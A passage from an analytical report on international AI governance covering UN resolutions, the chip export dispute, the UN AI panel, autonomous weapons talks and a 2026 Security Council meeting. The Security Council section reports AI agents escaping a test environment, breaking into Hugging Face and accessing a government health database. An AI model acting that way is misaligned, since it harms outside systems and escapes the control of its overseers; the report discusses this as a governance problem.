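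On an ordinary reading of the clause, Fu had a point, because a rule that allows an investment in a French chip company but forbids the same investment in a Chinese one discriminates between them. But the clause covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and the resolutions cover only civilian AI. The United States could reply that its restrictions fall outside the resolutions because it restricts trade and investment that might help the Chinese military. Neither resolution specifies who decides whether a chip or an investment counts as civilian.

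### What China left out

China had set out its own views in full a few months earlier in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip rule. The initiative asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and condemns technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also favours UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

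Most of this is missing from the July 2024 resolution. The equal right became a line saying that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in AI, with a reminder to respect intellectual property. The attack on coercive measures became an expression of concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI. Both China and the United States could accept this wording because China considers the chip controls to be such actions and the United States does not.

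The resolution also gives the UN a smaller role than Chinese officials suggest. The Assembly supports "a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" for the UN, a role it has had for decades. The Belt and Road Portal's summary omits the word "development" and describes a central role in international cooperation. A reader of that summary could think that 193 states had endorsed the UN as the main authority on AI, as Fu and his colleagues wanted, when they had endorsed its work on aid.

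China gained by putting its name to a text on development that a large majority co-sponsored and that the United States supported, even as it tried to slow China's AI industry. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity, which kept the subject on its agenda.

The Biden administration also gained. China's text mentions human rights several times, reaffirms the American resolution and repeats its central phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", which Biden had used in the title of his October 2023 executive order on AI. The two resolutions were also Blinken's best evidence for the "global consensus on AI" that he claimed in December 2024, though they supported that claim only if chips were left out.

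A few months later, the United States and every member of the European Union voted against China's resolution on peaceful uses. They were willing to support Chinese texts on access to technology as long as the texts did not criticise their export controls.

### Why all three texts exclude military AI

Both resolutions exclude military AI. The American resolution does so by definition, limiting the term "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to systems "in the non-military domain". China's resolution states that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".

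Leaving military AI out of the resolutions suited both the United States and China. The United States bases its chip controls mainly on military dangers, so it could promise wide access to civilian AI without, in its view, agreeing to lift any control. China could support rules on safety and human rights without answering questions about its armed forces. Many other states wanted to keep weapons out of a discussion about AI in schools and on farms.

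During the negotiations on the third resolution, governments tightened its limit to the non-military domain. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The third draft applied them to the resolution itself. The fourth draft, of 17 July 2025, extended them to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and this wording remained in the final text.

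The last change limits what the Panel can examine in the dispute over chips, in which China and the United States accuse each other of inventing facts. The Panel may study whether a shortage of computing power holds back hospitals in poor countries, which would help to test China's complaint, but not whether the same chips help Chinese engineers to design missiles, which would help to test the American defence of export controls.

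### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Panel's forty members serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members assess existing research and publish a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that they may describe a policy's effects but not tell governments which policy to choose.

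Governments, companies and researchers discuss AI governance at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The first meeting was to produce only a summary by its two chairs. The chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance.

Developing countries had wanted more. In a statement on the day of adoption, the Group of 77 (2025), which speaks for China and over 130 developing countries, listed capacity-building, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and continuity for both bodies among its aims. It got capacity-building as a topic, but no money for it. The Secretariat must support both bodies from existing resources, and the Assembly may reconsider them at a review in its 2027–28 session. The group joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility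 for a willingness to compromise on its priorities.

The European Union had wanted an independent panel and a dialogue open to companies and civil society, and got both. Its delegate said the outcome showed the UN could still deal with fast-moving technology.

The Trump administration did not oppose the resolution, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American statement on the AI text. Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Kratsios had rejected centralized control at the Security Council the day before.

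### The American vote against the Panel's members

The United States objected openly on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the forty Panel members that the Secretary-General had proposed. It asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. AP (2026) described the result as an overwhelming approval. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had links to a Russian state-owned bank.

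According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

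This is a poor description of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend policy. The objection has more force against the Dialogue. "Common understandings" reached in 2027 will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, and governments could later cite them as norms. An administration that wants no such norms has a reason to resist early, but resisting in August 2025, when the Assembly was deciding whether to create the two bodies, would have been more consistent.

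The American vote had no practical effect. The Assembly appointed every expert on the Secretary-General's list, two of whom came from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The vote did put American isolation on the record. European governments, Canada, South Korea and Israel associated themselves with a statement welcoming the Panel, although most of them sided with the United States against China's resolution on peaceful uses.

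At the same meeting, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

### What the two bodies did in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the Panel. The report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

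The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the two chairs, was blunter, saying that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The other chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that if humanity stayed on its present course, it would miss the gains that AI promises.

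The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A film shown at the opening session cited thousands of participants and some 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. The Chinese news site Guancha, summarising a Christian Science Monitor report, wrote that Washington had sent one Commerce Department official of assistant-secretary rank to that week's UN meetings on AI, while China sent a high-level delegation. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that the heads of the leading American AI laboratories stayed away from the UN's AI summit that week.

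Linda Bonyo, who founded a Kenyan legal organisation, said that African organisers used to hold online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could join, and now hold them in the morning for the Chinese.

The United States has not withdrawn from technical work at the UN. During the Geneva week, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, announced a group to write standards for AI agents. One of its officials told the Monitor that the American government had approved creating the group but had not joined it.

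Meanwhile, the United States was gathering supporters for an alternative. On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The message was strange because the United States has the world's most extensive chip controls and Pax Silica encourages its members to coordinate theirs. In September a White House official said the United States would also press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

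### China's own organisation

China has also worked outside the bodies the Assembly created. In September 2024 it published a plan for AI capacity-building and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal circle of governments that meets to promote capacity-building. Such a group has no powers or budget of its own, but it lets China discuss positions with developing countries before negotiations begin.

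A broader Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes its thirteen points, which range from building AI infrastructure to norms for the use of AI. At the same conference in Shanghai, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify and that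 the organisation was not yet fully operational.

Brazil is also a founder. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows its minister for public services, Esther Dweck, at the signing. Brazil and Indonesia are among the five countries that came under the new American chip licence requirement that November, though there is no sign that their membership played a part.

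The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy has signed and that the organisation runs alongside the UN bodies, not within them. This is in tension with China's argument that the UN should be at the centre. Guterres welcomed the organisation at the conference and said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI, yet it has about a fifth of the UN's membership. But unlike the clubs China complains about, it was not set up to withhold technology from outsiders.

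The organisation's influence may come more from Chinese products than from documents. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* suggests that standards could spread along with Chinese infrastructure and cheap open models. It also notes that users can get some leading Chinese models to break their safety rules more easily than comparable Western ones. If the organisation led to better testing, countries that use those models would benefit, whatever China's motives.

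In response, the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity that they could not also join the Chinese framework. Kazakhstan had signed the statement and joined the framework. Reuters saw the draft in August 2026, but it is not clear whether Washington sent it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, the letter read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Pax Silica binds its members no more than an Assembly resolution does.

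### Whether texts that bind nobody matter

Critics of the three resolutions can point to the chip quota that the Biden administration imposed on about 120 countries in January 2025. Ten months earlier it had asked every state to work for equitable access to AI, but no court could enforce that text against it. In the resolutions, the Assembly mostly "encourages" and "calls upon" states, and it sets no deadlines and provides no money. If the United States and China can both support the resolutions and then carry on exactly as before, the resolutions probably don't require anything of them.

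That criticism is right about access and technology transfer. It is less convincing about the 2025 resolution, because the Assembly can create bodies and appoint their members. The United States tried to stop the appointments and failed, and the Panel reported on time. A government that ignores the report still has to answer other governments that quote it.

Supporters of the Panel hope it will do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did for the climate. That body published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate treaty two years later. Oweke argues more cautiously in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the AI Panel could give governments shared evidence if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

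Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow and tends to weaken the wording, but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The 2025 resolution includes no such step for the AI Panel. The Panel can therefore write more freely and quickly, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say that it never agreed to it, as the United States has in effect done in advance.

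The Panel could help most in the dispute over chips by studying the narrow question of how far export controls, as opposed to a lack of electricity, money or skills, keep developing countries from using AI. China and the United States have both made confident claims about this with little evidence, and an answer would undercut the claims of at least one of them. The question is civilian, so it falls within the Panel's mandate. The Panel's next report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

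## Talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The three AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted without a vote do not cover military AI. Governments argue about limits on it mainly in Geneva, but also in the Assembly's First Committee and at separate summits. A government can find it much harder to support a norm that would forbid a weapon its own army wants than to praise agreed norms in a debate about schools and hospitals.

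An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. For example, a drone qualifies if it finds and attacks tanks by itself after a soldier launches it over a stretch of front, but not if a pilot steers it. Officials disagree about whether armies already use such weapons. Brazil's delegate told a conference in November 2026 that they do, but three months earlier the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm a single case, according to Burkhalter, a Swiss journalist.

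### The Geneva talks and their consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, for example on landmines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, including China, Russia, the United States, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The parties last agreed to restrict a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on landmines.

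The parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Many countries wanted a ban by the review conference of December 2021. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the opponents (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*), and the conference ended without a ban. In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because of that last phrase, a government could work on the text for three years without accepting that it would ever become law.

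### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires human judgement and control to ensure that armies obey those laws. It also lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

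Brazil's delegate told the same meeting that the final text no longer required autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable and their use to be traceable, as every earlier draft had. The final text also had weaker prohibitions. The loss of predictability matters most, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack will harm too many civilians. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes but didn't name them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names them, though he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A Reuters report by Le Poidevin (2026), *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, also singled out Russia and the United States on the day the experts finished.

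At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It added that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive, which fits its preference for bodies where it can block a decision.

The United States praised the report and asked for several more years of talks, with more sessions each year, technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply existing law. India also wanted more time, and said that future rules on weapons must not impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use of emerging technologies". China makes the same argument against export controls.

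In a brief statement, China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, reached through "consensus-based negotiations". The delegate did not say whether the rules should be binding.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and several other states wanted to start negotiating. Panama was tired of the format and suggested cutting the meetings to five days if states merely renewed the old mandate.

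### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia held up the first day with a dispute about the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The coalition put the number of opponents worldwide at about a dozen, according to Edwards' *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

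Under a majority rule the sponsors would have won. In Løvold's account, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, instead surrounded all the operative parts of their proposal by Thursday evening. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though nobody seemed to know what the term meant. The majority kept making concessions through the night, and at about two in the morning it offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

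The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether to make it a binding protocol. Russia, or any other party, can therefore block the content first and the legal form later.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as partners in weakening the text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates wanted a text everyone could accept. The United States still did not want a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states can negotiate a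 whole treaty in fifteen months.

Russia's obstruction helped other governments that had doubts, including the United States, which never had to show whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate alone. Bot Mutiny also lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could support negotiations on "a future instrument". This committed it to very little, since an instrument need not be a treaty.

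Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Singapore had given a better defence of the slow approach in September, when its delegate said a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build autonomous weapons stayed out.

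The history of landmines partly supports both sides of that argument. In 1997, a group of states dissatisfied with the 1996 rules negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend their borders with Russia. A ban without the major powers can change what most armies do, but it is weakest among members that feel most threatened by a country outside it.

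About a third of UN members have not joined the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because non-members were excluded from the negotiations.

### What China would ban

China told the experts in April 2018 that it wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In working papers of 2018 and 2022 it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

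- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervenes in or controls any part of the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics say that this definition excludes the weapons that states are actually building. A drone that hunts tanks, for example, has only the first of the five features, so the ban would not cover it. A soldier chooses the area and the type of target and can call the drone back, and its software doesn't change in flight. No sensible army wants a weapon that it cannot stop, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that strike at random. On this reading, China could sign its own ban without cancelling any weapons programme.

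China's position can reasonably be defended. Its 2022 paper has a second category, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which must comply with the rules that protect civilians and which people must be able to suspend at any time. Many European governments also want to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. Banning a weapon that nobody uses can also be worthwhile. The convention's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely, and the ban has largely held. China also joined the September consensus on a description of autonomous weapons that Italy's delegate called "broad enough" for later refinement, so it has not insisted on limiting the discussion to weapons with its five features.

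The reply works only if the conditions in the second category become law, since the real weapons fall into that category. China has been vague about this. Bot Mutiny counts it among the states that in November expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, which would make it more open to one than the United States and Russia. But Chinese diplomats could see that Russia was going to block a protocol, so China risked little by offering support. The offer would mean more if China said which of its own weapons a protocol should restrict.

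### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Austria led the resolution, which passed 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against and China abstained. The resolution stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it did not restrict any weapons. China's resolution on peaceful uses had made a similar request two years earlier. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a later version of the autonomous weapons resolution in the First Committee.

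The United States changed its votes on military AI more broadly in the same way. In 2024 the committee approved a resolution on the subject by 165 to 2, with the United States and China in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the next version passed a year later by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted no, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Its delegation warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution's most concrete step was a three-day meeting for governments to exchange views.

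The committee also voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in charge of any decision to use the weapons. Biden and Xi had affirmed that principle together a year earlier, but under Trump the United States voted against the resolution. Russia also opposed it.

The United States changed its votes when the president changed, but it remained opposed to a binding treaty. In 2021, Biden's diplomats had already rejected a binding ban on autonomous weapons and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

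### Voluntary declarations

The Biden administration put that preference into practice with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced in February 2023 and revised that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test them throughout their service life, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised one dropped this. Most of the measures resembled existing Pentagon policy, so the United States was asking others to accept limits it had already set itself. Most of the governments that endorsed the declaration are American allies. China, Russia, India and Brazil have not endorsed it.

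The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These also produce texts that bind nobody. The major powers' record on the four texts is as follows:

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 states | yes | yes | no |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | nearly 60 | yes | no | no |
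| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no | no |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | no | no | no |

The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit. China endorsed the short, general text from The Hague but declined to endorse the more detailed one from Seoul, which included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. That sentence was probably not why China declined, since Xi agreed to the same principle with Biden two months later.

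Spain hosted the third summit, which had been postponed from September 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended signed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. BTW Media reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments support responsible AI in theory but fear falling behind if their adversaries ignore the rules. That fear is a good reason to be wary of a treaty, but not to refuse a declaration that a government could drop as soon as an adversary cheated.

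*Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*, from the American think tank CFR, advises the middle powers to continue the summits with or without Washington and Beijing, and to use them to train officials and write practical guidance. The middle powers could do this quite well, but if Washington and Beijing stayed out, most of the weapons that worry people would belong to countries outside the arrangement.

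### Consensus in principle and limits in practice

Russia has been the most consistent of the three powers. It has opposed binding rules in Geneva, the resolutions in New York and the voluntary texts. It also insists on consensus, seemingly because this lets it block rules that would bind it. Its support for consensus is therefore not evidence that it would accept such rules.

China's record is more mixed. In October 2026 the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo again called for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China has signed one declaration, declined three, abstained on the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and offered to ban a kind of weapon that hardly anyone wants. It has been more willing than Russia to discuss limits, but has yet to accept one that would clearly require it to give something up. *Prospects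 Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, accuses both Washington and Beijing of abandoning efforts to prevent the worst uses of AI in war. That is a fair criticism of China's conduct at the last two summits, though harsh on its conduct in Geneva.

The United States rejects UN control of AI in general, but in September it praised the Geneva process for having "just shown that it can deliver". It too likes a forum where it can block decisions. The European powers vote for the resolutions and sign the declarations, but several resisted a binding treaty in November.

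A government's military plans predict its position better than its speeches about consensus. Most of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty have small arms industries and would give up little. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army but also wants binding rules. It faces a richer rival in India and would gain if both were restrained. Ukraine's position is harder to explain. It depends on drones to survive and has good reason to want them more autonomous, yet Bot Mutiny lists it among the countries willing to accept a new protocol.

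## The Security Council and the Trump–Xi summit in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, as Hendrix reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (2026). The next day the heads of the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common safety standards. Trump nevertheless accepted an arrangement with China, the main rival of the United States. He met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, and by the end of Xi's visit they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

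Trump was also answering his own country's AI industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported him. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump replied online, calling the threat to humanity a "hoax" and saying that AI needed no safeguard but a "high IQ" president. He told the Assembly that people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

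António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same session that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us". Just before the session opened, leaders of more than twenty countries, mostly European, had called for binding safety measures, a call that neither the United States nor China supported. Other leaders shared Trump's dislike of regulation. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, warned that state control of AI would let governments limit what other people create.

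### What the briefers asked for

France held the Council's presidency in September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. One of those risks is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it.

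Delegates had real examples to draw on. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

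Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He conceded that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and called for the licensing of frontier AI.

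The four briefers' other proposals overlapped a good deal, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents had done. He was more worried than the others about concentration, and said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

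Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have a way to verify each other's commitments, and to report incidents that matter to global security. The ban alone would add little, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons however a state makes them. That convention has no inspection system, so his verification proposal is more valuable, and harder to achieve.

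These proposals concern how developers test and run their models, and how quickly other people learn that something has gone wrong. A government could accept all of them without changing its rules on who may buy AI chips.

### Whether the Chinese companies spoke

France also invited two Chinese developers of large models, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Before the meeting, Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that both were expected to brief the Council. One Chinese economist welcomed the invitation as recognition that AI governance needs all the major technology players.

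The two companies almost certainly did not speak. Xinhua's English and Chinese reports of the meeting name only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as invited speakers, and a Chinese state news agency would be unlikely to leave out a Chinese company. Neither report explains the absence. The Council therefore heard American executives describe failures at American companies but had no first-hand account of how Chinese developers test their models, though any common standard would have to cover developers in both countries.

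### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, accepted that countries could talk about AI but said such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He told the Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He added the United States wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits".

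His tone was slightly milder than in 2025, when he had rejected all efforts at centralized control, but he still offered countries AI through their relationship with the United States. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department had called this idea "innovation sovereignty" and urged free-market economies to pursue it through partnerships with one another, IANS reported. Under this approach, a country outside the partnership has no claim on the technology.

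A respectable argument for Kratsios's caution is that nobody can yet verify what an AI laboratory is doing inside another country, so a worldwide limit might bind only the governments that keep their word. That is a reason to work on verification, which Amodei had just asked the Council to support. It is a weak reason to oppose shared definitions or incident reports, which would be useful even if some states cheated.

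*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as alone in its view that AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules, and contrasts Trump even with Xi. This is accurate for the 23 September meeting but less so for the Assembly as a whole, where Nigeria and Argentina had their own reasons to fear regulation.

### Fu Cong's right to choose

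China's ambassador, Fu Cong, raised his complaint about access at a meeting about safety. According to Xinhua, he said every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its needs and the laws of the market. He objected to exclusive "small circles" and to forcing countries to take sides. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also warned major powers against using their strength in AI to pursue "digital hegemony".

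A right to choose differs from the right to use technology "on an equal footing" that Fu had claimed in 2024. A right to choose protects a buyer against pressure from a third country. For example, a government that wanted Chinese models could cite it if Washington told that government to stay out of China's new AI organisation. The right is less useful against an export control, because a buyer can choose only from what sellers will sell. Using it against export controls would also be awkward for China, which in October proposed new export restrictions on its own AI technology.

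Fu made a new argument linking access to safety. He said that exclusive groups would split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems, which would endanger global security. His concern is reasonable for incident reports, which are hard to compare if American and Chinese developers define an incident differently. But the two countries could use the same definition without selling each other chips, so his argument supports common standards much better than it supports open trade.

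He also asked for emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, public oversight of technology companies, and human control of final decisions in war. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for all this, and hoped for an early framework based on broad consensus. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This position does differ from the American one, but it is easy to hold while Washington blocks any such framework. China had also just declined to support the mostly European call for binding measures. In the reports of his speech, Fu named no limit that Chinese developers would have to accept.

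### Russia's national controls

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state decides in practice what form that control takes. He listed possible methods, including making systems more reliable, restricting them to fewer types of target, limiting how long and where they operate, and switching them off in time. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reports his speech at length in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026).

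These rules are sensible for a drone but less helpful for an agent that escapes from a laboratory's computers, because its operators have lost the control they would need for "switching it off in time".

Repkin said Russia did not object to international dialogue on AI, including its military use, if the dialogue was inclusive, took place between governments and rested on consensus. Limiting it to governments would exclude people like the four briefers who had just spoken. Together with national control, requiring consensus would mean that no state had to follow a safety rule it had not chosen. He also asked for fair and non-discriminatory access to AI for all states, especially in the Global South, a position close to China's.

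He repeated Russia's complaint that Western states are over-represented in the Council. He wanted a separate UN process on information security to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the Geneva expert group to discuss military AI. He praised that group's September report. Two months later, Russia prevented the group from getting a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### France, the United Kingdom and Liberia

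Barrot compared AI to nuclear technology and said countries together "must now regulate AI" to benefit from it and avoid the worst, according to Borenstein and Peltz. According to 尚 and 谭, he said developers must not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control them. He wanted states to write the rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism.

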